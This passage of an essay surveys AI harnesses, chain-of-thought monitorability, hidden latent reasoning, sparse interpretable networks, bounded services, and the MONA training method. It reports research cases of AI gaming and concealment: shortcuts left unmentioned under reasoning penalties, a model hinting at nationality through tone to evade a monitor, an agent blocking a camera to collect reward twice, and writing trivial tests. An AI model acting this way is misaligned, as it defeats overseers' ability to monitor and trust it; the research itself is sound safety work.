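| Editing spreadsheets | 31.0 | 39.0 | 44.0 |
| Using several apps together | 26.8 | 48.2 | 58.9 |
| Finding ingredients for a chemical | 12.0 | 38.0 | 30.0 |
| Average | 23.3 | 41.7 | 44.3 |

On average, the trained model did slightly better without the specialised harness than the original model did with it. The spreadsheet and app harnesses mostly contained procedures the model could learn, such as looking at a file before editing it and checking it afterwards. The chemistry harness also supplied software for checking molecules and knowledge of reactions, and training recovered only part of its benefit.

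Corrections to the model's own attempts were essential. When Ye and colleagues trained it on recordings of GPT-5.6 Sol doing the chemistry tasks alone, it still solved only 12% of them. They suggest that a strong model's recordings rarely include the mistakes a weak model makes, so the weak model doesn't learn to recover from those mistakes.

The trained model still needed the loop and the command line. Some other parts of a harness, such as managing a conversation that gets too long, are also hard to teach this way because they aren't responses the model could give.

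### What a model can't do in one pass

*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, October 2026) shows that a model may be able to do every step of a harness's work but not the whole job alone. This theoretical result helps explain why some of the harness has to stay.

One example task is to decide whether any route leads from a start to a target on a map of points joined by one-way links. The harness keeps a list of the points it has reached. For each point on the list, it has the model check for a link to each of the other points. It adds any new points to the list, and stops when it finds the target or has no points left to try. A map of 1,000 points takes at most a million checks, each of which only requires the model to look up one entry in a table of links.

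Without the harness, the model must answer from the whole table at once. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can do one after another in a single pass. Under standard assumptions, it can then only solve problems in TC⁰, a class that circuits of fixed depth can solve. Route-finding is among the hardest problems in another class, NL, and most researchers believe that TC⁰ doesn't contain all of NL. If they are right, training cannot make such a model solve every case as the maps grow.

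Gai and colleagues prove that a chain of thought doesn't change this if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input's size. For the table of a million possible links, that means a small multiple of 20 tokens. So few different chains are possible at that length that a fixed-depth circuit could check them all at once.

The proof doesn't cover long chains of thought, which give a model many more steps. In an experiment on arithmetic problems with 20 steps, models trained to write out only a few of the steps did far worse alone than in a harness. Models trained to write out 19 or 20 steps did as well without the harness as with it.

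The researchers also tested a harness on competition mathematics. It called a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, first to produce separate solutions and then to combine them. With 85 calls it reached 43.6% accuracy. A copy of the model trained to reproduce the whole process in one response levelled off near 36%, but a larger model with 4 billion parameters closed the gap. A better model can therefore replace a particular harness, although people could then build a larger harness around the better model.

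This doesn't contradict Ye and colleagues' success, because their trained model could still act, see the result and act again. A model with a command line could also write and run a route-finding program. The theorem is therefore a good reason to keep a loop, some storage and a way to run code, but not to add a planner.

### Which parts keep their value

How hard the task is for the model explains much of the disagreement between these studies. A very weak model can't use an elaborate harness. For example, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 23.3% with Ye and colleagues' minimal harness and 15.9% with Claude Code. A somewhat better model can use the extra structure to avoid mistakes, and a model that has mastered the task no longer makes those mistakes. This would explain why OpenCode's lead nearly disappeared for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on bug repair but not on whole programs. It also implies that the lead on whole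 programs will shrink as models improve.

But the limits of a test can produce the same pattern. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, ran five harnesses on four models small enough for a home graphics card. One harness was so hard for small models to use that the effect of harnesses seemed to grow with model size, while perfect scores on some tasks made the effect seem to shrink. Wang and Huang concluded that they couldn't determine the trend.

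Wang and Huang's results do show that a minimal harness can be too hard for a small model to use. With mini-SWE-agent, 69% of runs ended without any of the required files, compared with 6% for Mingbird, which they designed for small models. Mingbird's main feature, a set of checks before it accepts a job as finished, made little difference to the scores. A simple rule against repeating the same action mattered much more for the smallest model.

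A component's value also depends on what it supplies. Hu and colleagues added components to mini-SWE-agent one at a time and measured the change in its ProgramBench score.

| Component added | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for finding, reading and editing files | +4.6 | +3.5 |
| Subagents designed for this task | +5.9 | +4.5 |
| Shortening the conversation | −4.9 | −3.9 |
| All components together | +7.4 | +6.2 |

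To-do lists, which are mostly advice, brought small gains, and tools brought larger ones. Shortening the conversation, which removes some of the model's memory, hurt performance. Extra computation helped only when it was well directed. Subagents with general roles such as "architecture design" lowered the score, though they also made many more tool calls than mini-SWE-agent alone. The successful subagents had specific jobs, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's. Those jobs supplied knowledge of how to do the task, and two of the stronger open-weight models still benefited from it.

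The same distinction appears when a stronger model uses the harnesses from Ye and colleagues' study. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 1 point on spreadsheets and lost about 2 on apps, where it already completed 96% of the tasks. It gained 16 points on chemistry, where the harness supplied software and specialist knowledge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which started lower on all three, also gained 16 points on apps.

Advice can also lower performance as it accumulates. In one HarnessX run on customer-service conversations, the system kept adding reminders to the instructions for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The first few raised the success rate, but later ones conflicted with them, and the sixth lowered the rate from 94.7% to 80.7%. The rate recovered after the system replaced the reminders with a different design.

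These results broadly support Sutton's prediction for advice, but much less for memory, tools and well-directed computation. A loop with a command line is close to a general method because it assumes so little about the task. More specialised tools may also last, but people may not have to write them. GPT-6 Astra, for example, wrote its own harness when it won NetHack. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues consider that future models might design tools as they need them, but still expect harnesses to remain at least as important as they are now.

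Their main reason for taking harnesses seriously is cost. Across 18 models, they found that switching from a general-purpose harness to a specialised one could sometimes deliver the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price, though they warn that the specialised harnesses may fit their benchmarks too closely. In Hu and colleagues' tests on SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode nearly doubled the text that Qwen3.7-Max read per bug, but reduced it by 37% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A developer using the DeepSeek model might therefore choose OpenCode to save money, even though it fixes hardly any more bugs.

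## Readable reasoning and sparse networks: structure kept so that people can inspect a model

Developers have little reason to keep a part of a harness once that part no longer improves results. But they might keep a structure that lets people see how a model reaches its answers, even if it makes the model perform somewhat worse. In today's language models, the most important example is that they do their longest reasoning in writing, which people can read. OpenAI has also built small networks with so few internal connections that people can trace them.

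### Why long reasoning passes through text

A language model makes one pass through its layers for each token it produces. Each layer can use results from the layers below it, including those from earlier positions in the text, but never from a layer above. The fixed number of layers, which accounts for Gai and colleagues' result, therefore limits how many steps can follow one another in a pass.

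Writing gets round the limit. Once the model has written a token, the token becomes part of the input, and the next pass can build on it from the first layer up. If a model with *L* layers writes *T* tokens before its answer, its longest possible chain of steps is

*L* × (*T* + 1)

With 100 layers and 50 tokens, the calculation takes 5,100 steps, but it has to pass through a token that people can read at least once every 100 steps. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) compares this text, the chain of thought, to the working people jot down for a hard maths problem.

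Transformers work this way largely because it lets developers train them on all the words of a text at once; nobody designed it as a safety feature. The restriction contains no knowledge of any task, so it isn't the kind of structure Sutton had in mind. But it limits how a general method can use computation, and his argument suggests that developers will remove it if they find something that scales better.

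### The case for keeping it readable

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued for preserving readable reasoning. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. They said that because models reason in human language, people or other models can read that reasoning and look for an intention to misbehave. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says this can be far more effective than watching only a model's actions and outputs.

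The case for keeping reasoning readable is strongest for hard tasks. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites earlier work showing that when a task is difficult enough, the written reasoning is a necessary part of the computation. On an easy task, the model can find the answer in one pass, and the text may only be a justification added afterwards.

Korbak and colleagues also called the opportunity fragile. A model has to write down its intermediate results, but it doesn't have to write them in plain English, and training that rewards only correct answers could make the text drift away from English. Developers could also adopt designs that reason without text. They asked developers to measure how well people can monitor their models, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train and release a model.

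Developers can sometimes keep reasoning readable by using more computation for each answer. OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one and be easier to monitor.

### Reasoning in vectors

A model discards a great deal of information when it turns its internal state into text. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys less than 17 bits. Just before that choice, the internal state might be a vector (a list) of 4,096 numbers, which takes up 65,536 bits at 16 bits each, although much of that space may hold nothing useful.

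In December 2024, Shibo Hao and colleagues, mostly at Meta, introduced Coconut, a method that skips the token and feeds the vector back as the next input. They began with a model trained on written solutions, then replaced the written steps with vectors in stages, starting from the first step. They tested it on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The table shows its accuracy and, in brackets, the average number of tokens or vectors it used.

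| Test | Written reasoning | Coconut | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8k) | 42.9% (25.0) | 34.1% (8.2) | 16.5% |
| Simple logic (ProntoQA) | 98.8% (92.5) | 99.8% (9.0) | 93.8% |
| Logic that requires search (ProsQA) | 77.5% (49.4) | 97.0% (14.2) | 76.7% |

Coconut did much better than written reasoning on the logic problems that require search. Hao and colleagues explain that a vector can represent several possible next steps at once, whereas a written step commits the model to one. On mathematics, Coconut scored almost nine percentage points lower than written reasoning. In 2025 a method called CODI, also tested with GPT-2, roughly matched written reasoning on the same mathematics test.

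Training a model to reason in vectors is also awkward. When the reasoning is text, a developer can supply a whole written solution and train on all its tokens at once. With vectors, the model has to calculate each one before it can start the next.

Looped transformers, a more modest change, run the same layers several times before producing each token, which multiplies *L* in the formula. With two loops, the 100-layer model could complete its 5,100 steps after writing 25 tokens instead of 50. ByteDance's 2025 Ouro models used loops to match ordinary models several times their size. Unlike Coconut, a looped model that still writes tokens has a fixed limit on the length of its hidden chain.

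### Does competition favour hidden reasoning?

In September 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used looping in GPT-6 Astra. Hashim quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who said that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned against a race into unmonitorability, which he worried confused reporting would set off. Pachocki also said that the depth of computation in current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, according to 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*.

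That essay, Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026), offers a simpler explanation for Astra's short chains of thought. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it writes out less reasoning. Within the GPT-5.6 family, Luna uses 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, but nobody concludes from this that Sol is harder to interpret. OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that Astra's reasoning has become harder to monitor, but Raschka sees no evidence that looping is the cause.

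If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra still has to write to carry out a long chain of steps. Competition may push developers towards somewhat more computation per token, but there is little sign yet that it is pushing them to abandon text. Coconut's clearest gains came from a very small model on artificial puzzles, and written reasoning is easier to train. Without text, developers would also lose a convenient way to find faults in their own models. They would soon switch despite these reasons if reasoning in vectors began to outperform written reasoning on valuable tasks, since competition tends to remove safeguards that reduce performance.

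### More work in each pass

Readable reasoning can become less useful even if nobody changes the architecture. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, found that models can do more without written reasoning as the base model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Developers have spent years trying to lower perplexity because it is a basic measure of how well a language model has learned.

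Some changes in architecture also helped models do more without writing out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could improve models' ability to control what their written reasoning contains. Wang, Low and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but they expect chain-of-thought monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent.

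In December, the UK AI Security Institute similarly concluded that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that Astra, without writing out its working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models solved problems that would take about 6 minutes.

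A better-trained network can fit more useful work into the same number of layers, much as a person who has practised arithmetic can add two-digit numbers without writing anything down. The limit on depth remains, but fewer tasks are hard enough that the model has to write out its reasoning. In the chess and robotics cases, engineers chose to remove a structure once learning had made it unnecessary. Here the structure stays in place, but ordinary progress makes it less useful for inspecting the model.

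These results show what models can do without written reasoning, but they don't measure how often models leave out something important when they do write. Many tasks people give agents take far longer than 40 minutes, so agents may still have to write out much of their planning. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) wants every leading developer to publish how its models' perplexity relates to the length of task they can do without written reasoning. This would give outsiders some warning, since developers know a base model's perplexity before they train it to reason.

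### When training penalises the text

Written reasoning can also lose its value for inspection because of how developers train it. Google found that it had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut, or "reward hack", is a way to earn a high score in training without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

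Google estimated the effect by analysing a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

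If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, say from 100 to 126, the number left unmentioned would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46. Anyone who judged the model only by its language would have thought the penalty was working.

In a comparable run, Google hid the reasoning from the process that applied the penalty, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions in the other run. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) cites the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

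A small amount of such pressure may do little harm. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded the written reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 mini, and saw no clear reduction in how well it could monitor them. It couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it still expects enough of this pressure to do damage.

Google's model kept reasoning in text, so the structure was still there. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* distinguishes two properties that help explain what went wrong. Legibility is whether a reader can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text contains everything needed to reach the answer. A legible chain of thought can still leave out the shortcut that produced the result.

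Developers may be able to restore some of what is lost. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), Bakker, Anwar and colleagues add a stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. Their measure is mutual information:

*I*(*C*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *C*)

Here *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the output *Y*, and *H*(*Y* | *C*) is the uncertainty that remains after reading the chain of thought *C*. Suppose a model is equally likely to give any of four answers, so the uncertainty is 2 bits. If the chain of thought narrows these to two equally likely answers, 1 bit remains, so the chain of thought has supplied 1 bit of information about the output.

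The researchers tried this on three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made harder to monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. The method also made unsafe responses easier to predict in models whose reasoning they had not altered. It doesn't train the model against a monitor, so it avoids the kind of pressure that Google applied by accident. But text can predict an answer without giving the real reason for it. For example, a chain of thought that ends "so the answer is B" predicts B very well, whatever caused the model to choose B.

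### Networks with most connections removed

Another way to inspect a model is to examine the computation itself. This is very hard in an ordinary, or dense, network because almost everything is connected to everything else. If every neuron takes input from 1,000 neurons in the layer below, a billion paths lead into a single neuron from three layers down, compared with 27 if every neuron takes only three inputs.

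*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), by Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, describes networks whose structure is restricted to make them easier to inspect. The team trained small transformers on computer code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was left. This restricts the network's form but gives it no knowledge of programming, so the model still has to learn how to use its connections.

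The team then looked for the smallest part of each network, called a circuit, that could do a given simple task. On average across the tasks, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with similar pretraining error.

One task was to close quoted text in Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. A person can check each step the sparse network uses to do this. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head, a component that draws information from earlier text, uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and the second's to copy its type.

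When the researchers disabled the few parts in a circuit and left the rest of the network intact, performance on the task fell severely, so the circuit was necessary for the task as well as sufficient. A chain of thought doesn't give the same guarantee, because text that looks like an explanation may have played no part in producing the answer.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights in one of OpenAI's sparse models, a matching pair of sparse and dense models trained on simple stories, and an ordinary dense model with 70 million parameters. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in the dense models.

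### The price of sparsity

Gao and colleagues estimated that their sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. This is partly because graphics processors gain little from zeros scattered through a network. Larger sparse models offered a better trade-off between ability and readability, but the team had trouble keeping circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

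Sparse networks sacrifice far more efficiency for safety than readable reasoning does, and no company could accept that loss for a leading general-purpose model. Better software might reduce the loss, as it has for equivariant networks, but the loss here is much larger. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) explores a more efficient way to find circuits by breaking weights into sparse parts.

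OpenAI's team also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one instead of replacing it. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", simple conversions between the internal states of the two networks. A calculation can start in one network, cross a bridge and continue in the other, and the training aims to keep text predictions accurate whichever route it takes. A company could then deploy the dense model and study the sparse one. But the explanation is only as good as the match between the two models, and the dense model may do things that the sparse one is too small to reproduce.

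Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott raised a more basic objection in 2025, arguing that AI systems are too complex for people to understand by working upwards from small mechanisms, and that researchers should study their large-scale behaviour instead. This resembles Sutton's point that the world is too complex for people's simple accounts of it. How a model matches quotation marks can be explained briefly, but there may be no short explanation of why it negotiates a contract the way it does, even if its network has few connections.

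## Supervised steps and bounded services: structure meant to limit what a system pursues

Readable reasoning and sparse networks help people see what a model is doing. Other proposals try to limit what a system pursues, either by dividing its work into small jobs or by rewarding only steps that a person considers sensible. Both approaches restrict how a system can learn and plan, so developers may have to give up some performance to use them.

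### Services instead of one agent

Many accounts of AI risk describe a single agent that improves itself and pursues long-term goals. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that developers could get the same abilities from a collection of AI services, each with a limited task. Developing new services would itself be one of these services.

For example, a translation system's goal ends with the sentence it has to translate, however capable the system becomes. Acquiring money or avoiding shutdown might help an agent with a long-term goal, but would waste the translation system's time, and Drexler expects optimisation to remove such behaviour. For a task as broad as cancer research, separate systems would run experiments, model biology and allocate money, while others criticised their proposals. No system would have curing cancer as its goal, so none would have a reason to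 steal resources or kidnap test subjects to achieve it.

In Drexler's proposal, each service could be a neural network trained end to end on its own task, but people would decide how to divide the work and connect the parts. Drexler expected this to help performance too. For example, a system that learned only from driving might know little about children chasing balls, because they are rare on roads, though common in playgrounds.

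Part of this forecast has aged badly. Drexler thought it implausible that training a single system by reinforcement learning would be the best way to get both witty conversation and skilful driving. Developers now use general models for very different jobs, and GPT-6 Astra has won NetHack and controlled robots. People can still give such a model a bounded job and no memory of other jobs, but the limit then comes from the software around the model rather than from the model itself. Drexler also conceded that interacting services might behave like an agent, and that somebody will probably build a general agent unless others actively prevent it.

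### Judging the steps

Dividing the work also lets people reward something other than the final result. *The spectrum* (2022), by Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant, contrasts training on outcomes with training on the process. Suppose someone asks whether iron supplements would help them. Training on outcomes might reward answers that users rate highly. A system trained on the process would instead clarify the question, search for studies, check whether each was a randomised trial with a low risk of bias, and summarise those that passed. People would supply examples and feedback for each step.

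This approach could handle questions whose answers take decades to appear, such as the long-term effects of a policy. The system would also have no outcome measure to game, which is why Ought calls the approach "safety by construction".

Ought acknowledges the pressure to train on outcomes instead. A developer can nearly always raise a chosen score by training all the steps together, but the steps then lose their separate meanings. For instance, the step that checks studies for bias might start passing studies that lead to popular answers. Ought describes the history of machine learning as "the bitter lesson of outcomes winning".

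In 2023 the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini made a related case for agents built around language models. Such an agent stores its goals, memories and plans as text, which a language model uses to choose actions. A person can state the goal in ordinary words instead of designing a reward, and can read the plan. Both advantages depend on the text actually guiding the agent's behaviour. The text becomes a less reliable guide when developers train the whole agent on results, because training may then favour behaviour that the written goal doesn't mention.

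### Why agents might win anyway

The best-known reply predates these proposals. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern responded to Holden Karnofsky's suggestion that advanced AI could be a tool like Google Maps, which recommends a route and leaves the driving to a person.

Gwern's economic argument is that people slow such a system down. If a person's approval takes up a fraction *h* of the time for each decision, and the software becomes *k* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

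1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*)

With *h* = 0.5, software that is ten times faster makes the process only 1.8 times faster, and no software can more than double the speed of the process. People may also stop contributing anything useful. In "advanced chess", where a person plays with a program's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. Later players mostly picked from the program's suggestions, and eventually lost games through mistakes as simple as a misclick.

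Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent, because the system can choose which data to learn from, which sources to consult and how long to compute. An agent can always decline to act, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool. As Gwern notes, this argument assumes that the agent can learn when not to act. It also assumes that the score measures what people want.

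Drexler replies that speed matters in high-frequency trading and missile defence, but much less in long-term strategy. If an AI system can make excellent decisions, it can also suggest excellent options for a person to choose from. But Drexler imagines a leader under time pressure scanning the options and choosing by instinct, and Gwern points out that a summary may leave out a plan's most important drawback. Under those conditions, the leader would still have the authority to choose but wouldn't have much control.

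This dispute is mainly about who approves a system's actions once it is in use. Developers can also limit a system earlier, by training it only on people's judgements of its steps, and then let it act alone.

### Approval in place of later rewards

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) describe a training method of this kind, developed at Google DeepMind, in *MONA*. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

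Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step with its own reward plus the rewards that follow. At step *i*, it favours actions that maximise the expected value of

*r*ᵢ + γ*r*ᵢ₊₁ + γ²*r*ᵢ₊₂ + …

where γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA maximises only

*r*ᵢ + *A*ᵢ

where *A*ᵢ is an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later on. The overseer looks ahead, but must not base the estimate on what actually happens.

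Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Its reward for the program is the share of its own tests that the program passes. With made-up numbers and γ = 1, the two methods credit the first step as follows:

| First step | Overseer's approval | Reward for the program | Credit in ordinary training | Credit in MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
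| Trivial tests | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

Ordinary training teaches the model to write trivial tests, because they make the next reward easy to earn, while MONA teaches it to write thorough ones. The MONA model's total reward is lower, at 1.4, but its program has passed more thorough tests.

MONA can work even if the overseer doesn't notice the trick. If the overseer gave both kinds of test 0.8, the model would still gain 0.4 from trivial tests in ordinary training, but nothing in MONA. If the overseer preferred the trivial tests, MONA would reinforce them too.

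### What the experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues ran the programming task with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Another language model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. Over ten training runs with each method, ordinary training earned higher rewards but produced programs that did worse on a separate set of high-quality tests. The setting was somewhat artificial because the researchers had to tell the model to be a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

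The researchers also had the model process loan applications. It first rewrote each application to remove the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. They had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time.

With ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet it hardly ever triggered the monitor. It had learned to hint at nationality through its tone. In one example, it described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and more doubtfully for an English one. When the researchers changed only the nationalities, the model's performance fell sharply. The same change had no effect on the model trained with MONA, which scored about as well as possible without knowing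 nationality.

The penalty may not have caused the concealment. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that the monitor rewarded mentions of nationality, but the model still hinted at nationality instead. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

The third experiment allowed longer plans. In a simple grid world, an agent had to push one box into a hole, and the task ended when a camera detected the box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push both in, which earned the reward twice. The MONA agent did not learn to do this. When the researchers made its approval signal less accurate, it had to plan somewhat further ahead to do the task well, but at some planning lengths it still succeeded without blocking the camera.

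### What MONA gives up

MONA limits learning to strategies whose value the overseer can see. This deliberately goes against Sutton and Barto's advice not to reward how an agent reaches its goal. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the drawback with AlphaGo's "move 37" against Lee Sedol, which baffled experts and at first looked like a blunder. MONA would have had great difficulty learning the move, because no overseer would have approved it. The researchers still think MONA could produce superhuman performance, since people can recognise a good plan they couldn't have devised themselves.

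The MONA paper doesn't recommend the method for today's systems, whose failures it describes as limited in harm and easier to detect. MONA also doesn't stop a model from cheating in a single step, for example by writing a program that recognises each test and returns a stored answer.

The protection disappeared when approval depended on results. In one version of the loan task, the researchers let a fixed model finish each application and based their approval on that model's decision. The model in training learned to signal nationality to the fixed model. Developers may be tempted to base approval on results because this usually raises the measured reward.

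### The competitive argument

Such losses of performance are part of a structure's safety cost, and they are the basis of a general argument that structure of this kind won't last:

1. The structure makes a system perform worse.
2. Developers select systems for performance.
3. Developers will therefore drop the structure.

The first premise fails when the structure also makes a system more reliable. In Starace's comparison, harnesses with a separate planner made fewer tool calls than the basic loop, yet recovered from mistakes more often on the harder questions. Gemini with a written plan was the cheapest combination at both levels of difficulty and the most accurate on the harder questions. Developers would keep such a structure for these benefits, at least until a better model worked as well without it.

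A lower score also does not always mean a worse result. MONA's reward on the programming task was lower, but its programs were better. In Go, the score measures exactly what the system is meant to achieve, so a restriction that ruled out move 37 would make its play worse.

Supervised steps and bounded services sometimes have only small drawbacks. Drexler argues that people could leave most basic research on algorithms to AI systems, since it doesn't affect the world directly, and save their attention for applications. Safety measures that don't divide up work can have large drawbacks too. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, cites a finding that safety training reduced models' reasoning accuracy by 7% to 31%.

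As for the second premise, companies clearly want capable agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that companies are building such agents because customers want them and it makes business sense. But customers also have to obey the law. Drexler notes that laws and institutional rules already require human oversight in medical research. A system that skipped the required reviews would be useless there, however fast it was. A lender that may not consider nationality could not lawfully use the extra accuracy in the loan experiment either, although it would first have to discover where that accuracy came from.

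Even if both premises hold, developers will drop the structure only if its drawbacks outweigh its value to them and nobody makes them keep it. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there". That is easier to defend than the claim that developers will always give in. They may also keep a structure in name after it has stopped working. Gwern cites signs that the US Air Force, which struggled to find enough drone pilots, was gradually turning human control into a rubber stamp.

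### Does the structure make answers safer?

Keeping a structure for safety makes sense only if it makes the system safer. Gringras tested whether harnesses change how safely models answer questions by giving six models the same questions directly and through three harnesses. One harness was a loop with simple tools such as a calculator, another had a second copy of the model criticise the answer, and the third divided each question among separate workers and combined their answers. The questions tested for social bias, false beliefs, agreeing with users to please them (sycophancy), and refusing the wrong requests. Gringras collected 62,808 answers and analysed 60,112 after removing faulty records.

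On average, 75.9% of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1% with the loop and 75.0% with the critic. Both differences fell within the two-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for practical equivalence. Dividing the question lowered the rate to 68.6%.

Much of that drop may come from the format of the questions. Most were multiple-choice, but the workers rarely saw the options, so they were answering a different kind of question. On one set of matched sycophancy questions, 33.7% of multiple-choice answers were safe, compared with 53.3% of open-ended ones, although Gringras had to score the two formats differently.

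Gringras then held the format constant in a smaller test and let three workers see the whole question. The harness made almost no difference. With multiple-choice questions, 772 of 1,100 answers were safe or correct with the harness, and the same number were without it. With open-ended questions, the numbers were 837 with the harness and 843 without it.

That result doesn't support the division of work that Drexler and Ought recommend, because each worker in the smaller test had the whole question. When the harness did divide questions, the workers lacked information they needed, which is a risk whenever one part of a system receives only part of the task. The critic, which resembles the reviewers that Drexler proposes, improved truthfulness by 4.1 percentage points and resistance to sycophancy by 2.1, but these gains didn't raise the overall rate.

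The effects also differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. Dividing the questions made Claude Opus 4.6 more sycophantic, lowering its score by 16.8 points, but raised Llama 4's score by 18.8. Developers therefore can't assume that a harness tested with one model will be equally safe with another. None of these questions gave a system a goal to pursue over many steps, so the study doesn't test whether bounded services or MONA would prevent the failures they are meant to prevent.

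### Safety methods that improve with computation

Another response to the bitter lesson is to look for safety methods that also benefit from computation. *The Sweet Lesson* (Hoogland, 2025) gives several examples. In debate, AI systems argue with each other, and a longer debate should give people more confidence that training is rewarding honesty. Yoshua Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI" would estimate the probability that an action leads to catastrophe, and its estimates should become more accurate with more computation. If such methods worked, safety could keep pace with capability.

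Brown (2025) presented a similar view on behalf of the researcher Stephen McAleer in *High-Compute Alignment & Control*. On this view, monitoring by a simpler model and corrections made after the main training may both fail, because an advanced model could appear well-behaved only when it needs to. McAleer proposes building safety into large-scale reinforcement learning, for example by having powerful agents compete to deceive and to detect deception.

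But more computation helps only if it brings the method closer to a safe result. Hoogland leaves open whether it does in each example. In debate, for instance, one system might win with an argument too convoluted for anyone to refute, and training might never reach the honest outcome that theory predicts.

Extra computation can make a system worse. A comment on Hoogland's essay gives the example of training a model against a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people would approve of. With more training, predicted approval keeps rising, but the true quality of the answers eventually falls as the model learns to exploit the network's errors. A larger reward model reduces the problem. Safety therefore depends on how computation is divided between the overseer and the system it oversees.

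The competitive argument applies here too, because computation spent on oversight can't be used to improve the product. Bengio believes Scientist AI's costs would stay competitive with those of the agent it monitors. If they did, developers would have less reason to drop it.

Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues that leaving these problems for future AI systems to solve is unlikely to work, although AI should do a growing share of safety research. It predicts no clear interval between the arrival of AI that can do expert research on its own and the widespread use of powerful agents, so AI won't have time to solve the problems first. It also argues that a single brilliant idea is unlikely to make AI safe, and that safety will probably require several layers of defence.

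## Safety filters: limits enforced outside the learner

Unlike MONA, which changes what a system learns, a safety filter blocks or corrects unsafe actions from outside the learner, so training cannot override it. Engineers can sometimes prove that a filter prevents a particular kind of accident, but the proof depends on a description of the world that somebody has to supply.

### Shielding

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues built filters called shields from a precise statement of what must never happen and a simplified model of how the environment can behave.

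One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An agent opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to save energy, but the tank must never overflow or run dry. Each second, between 0 and 1 litre flows out, and 1 to 2 litres flow in when the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds.

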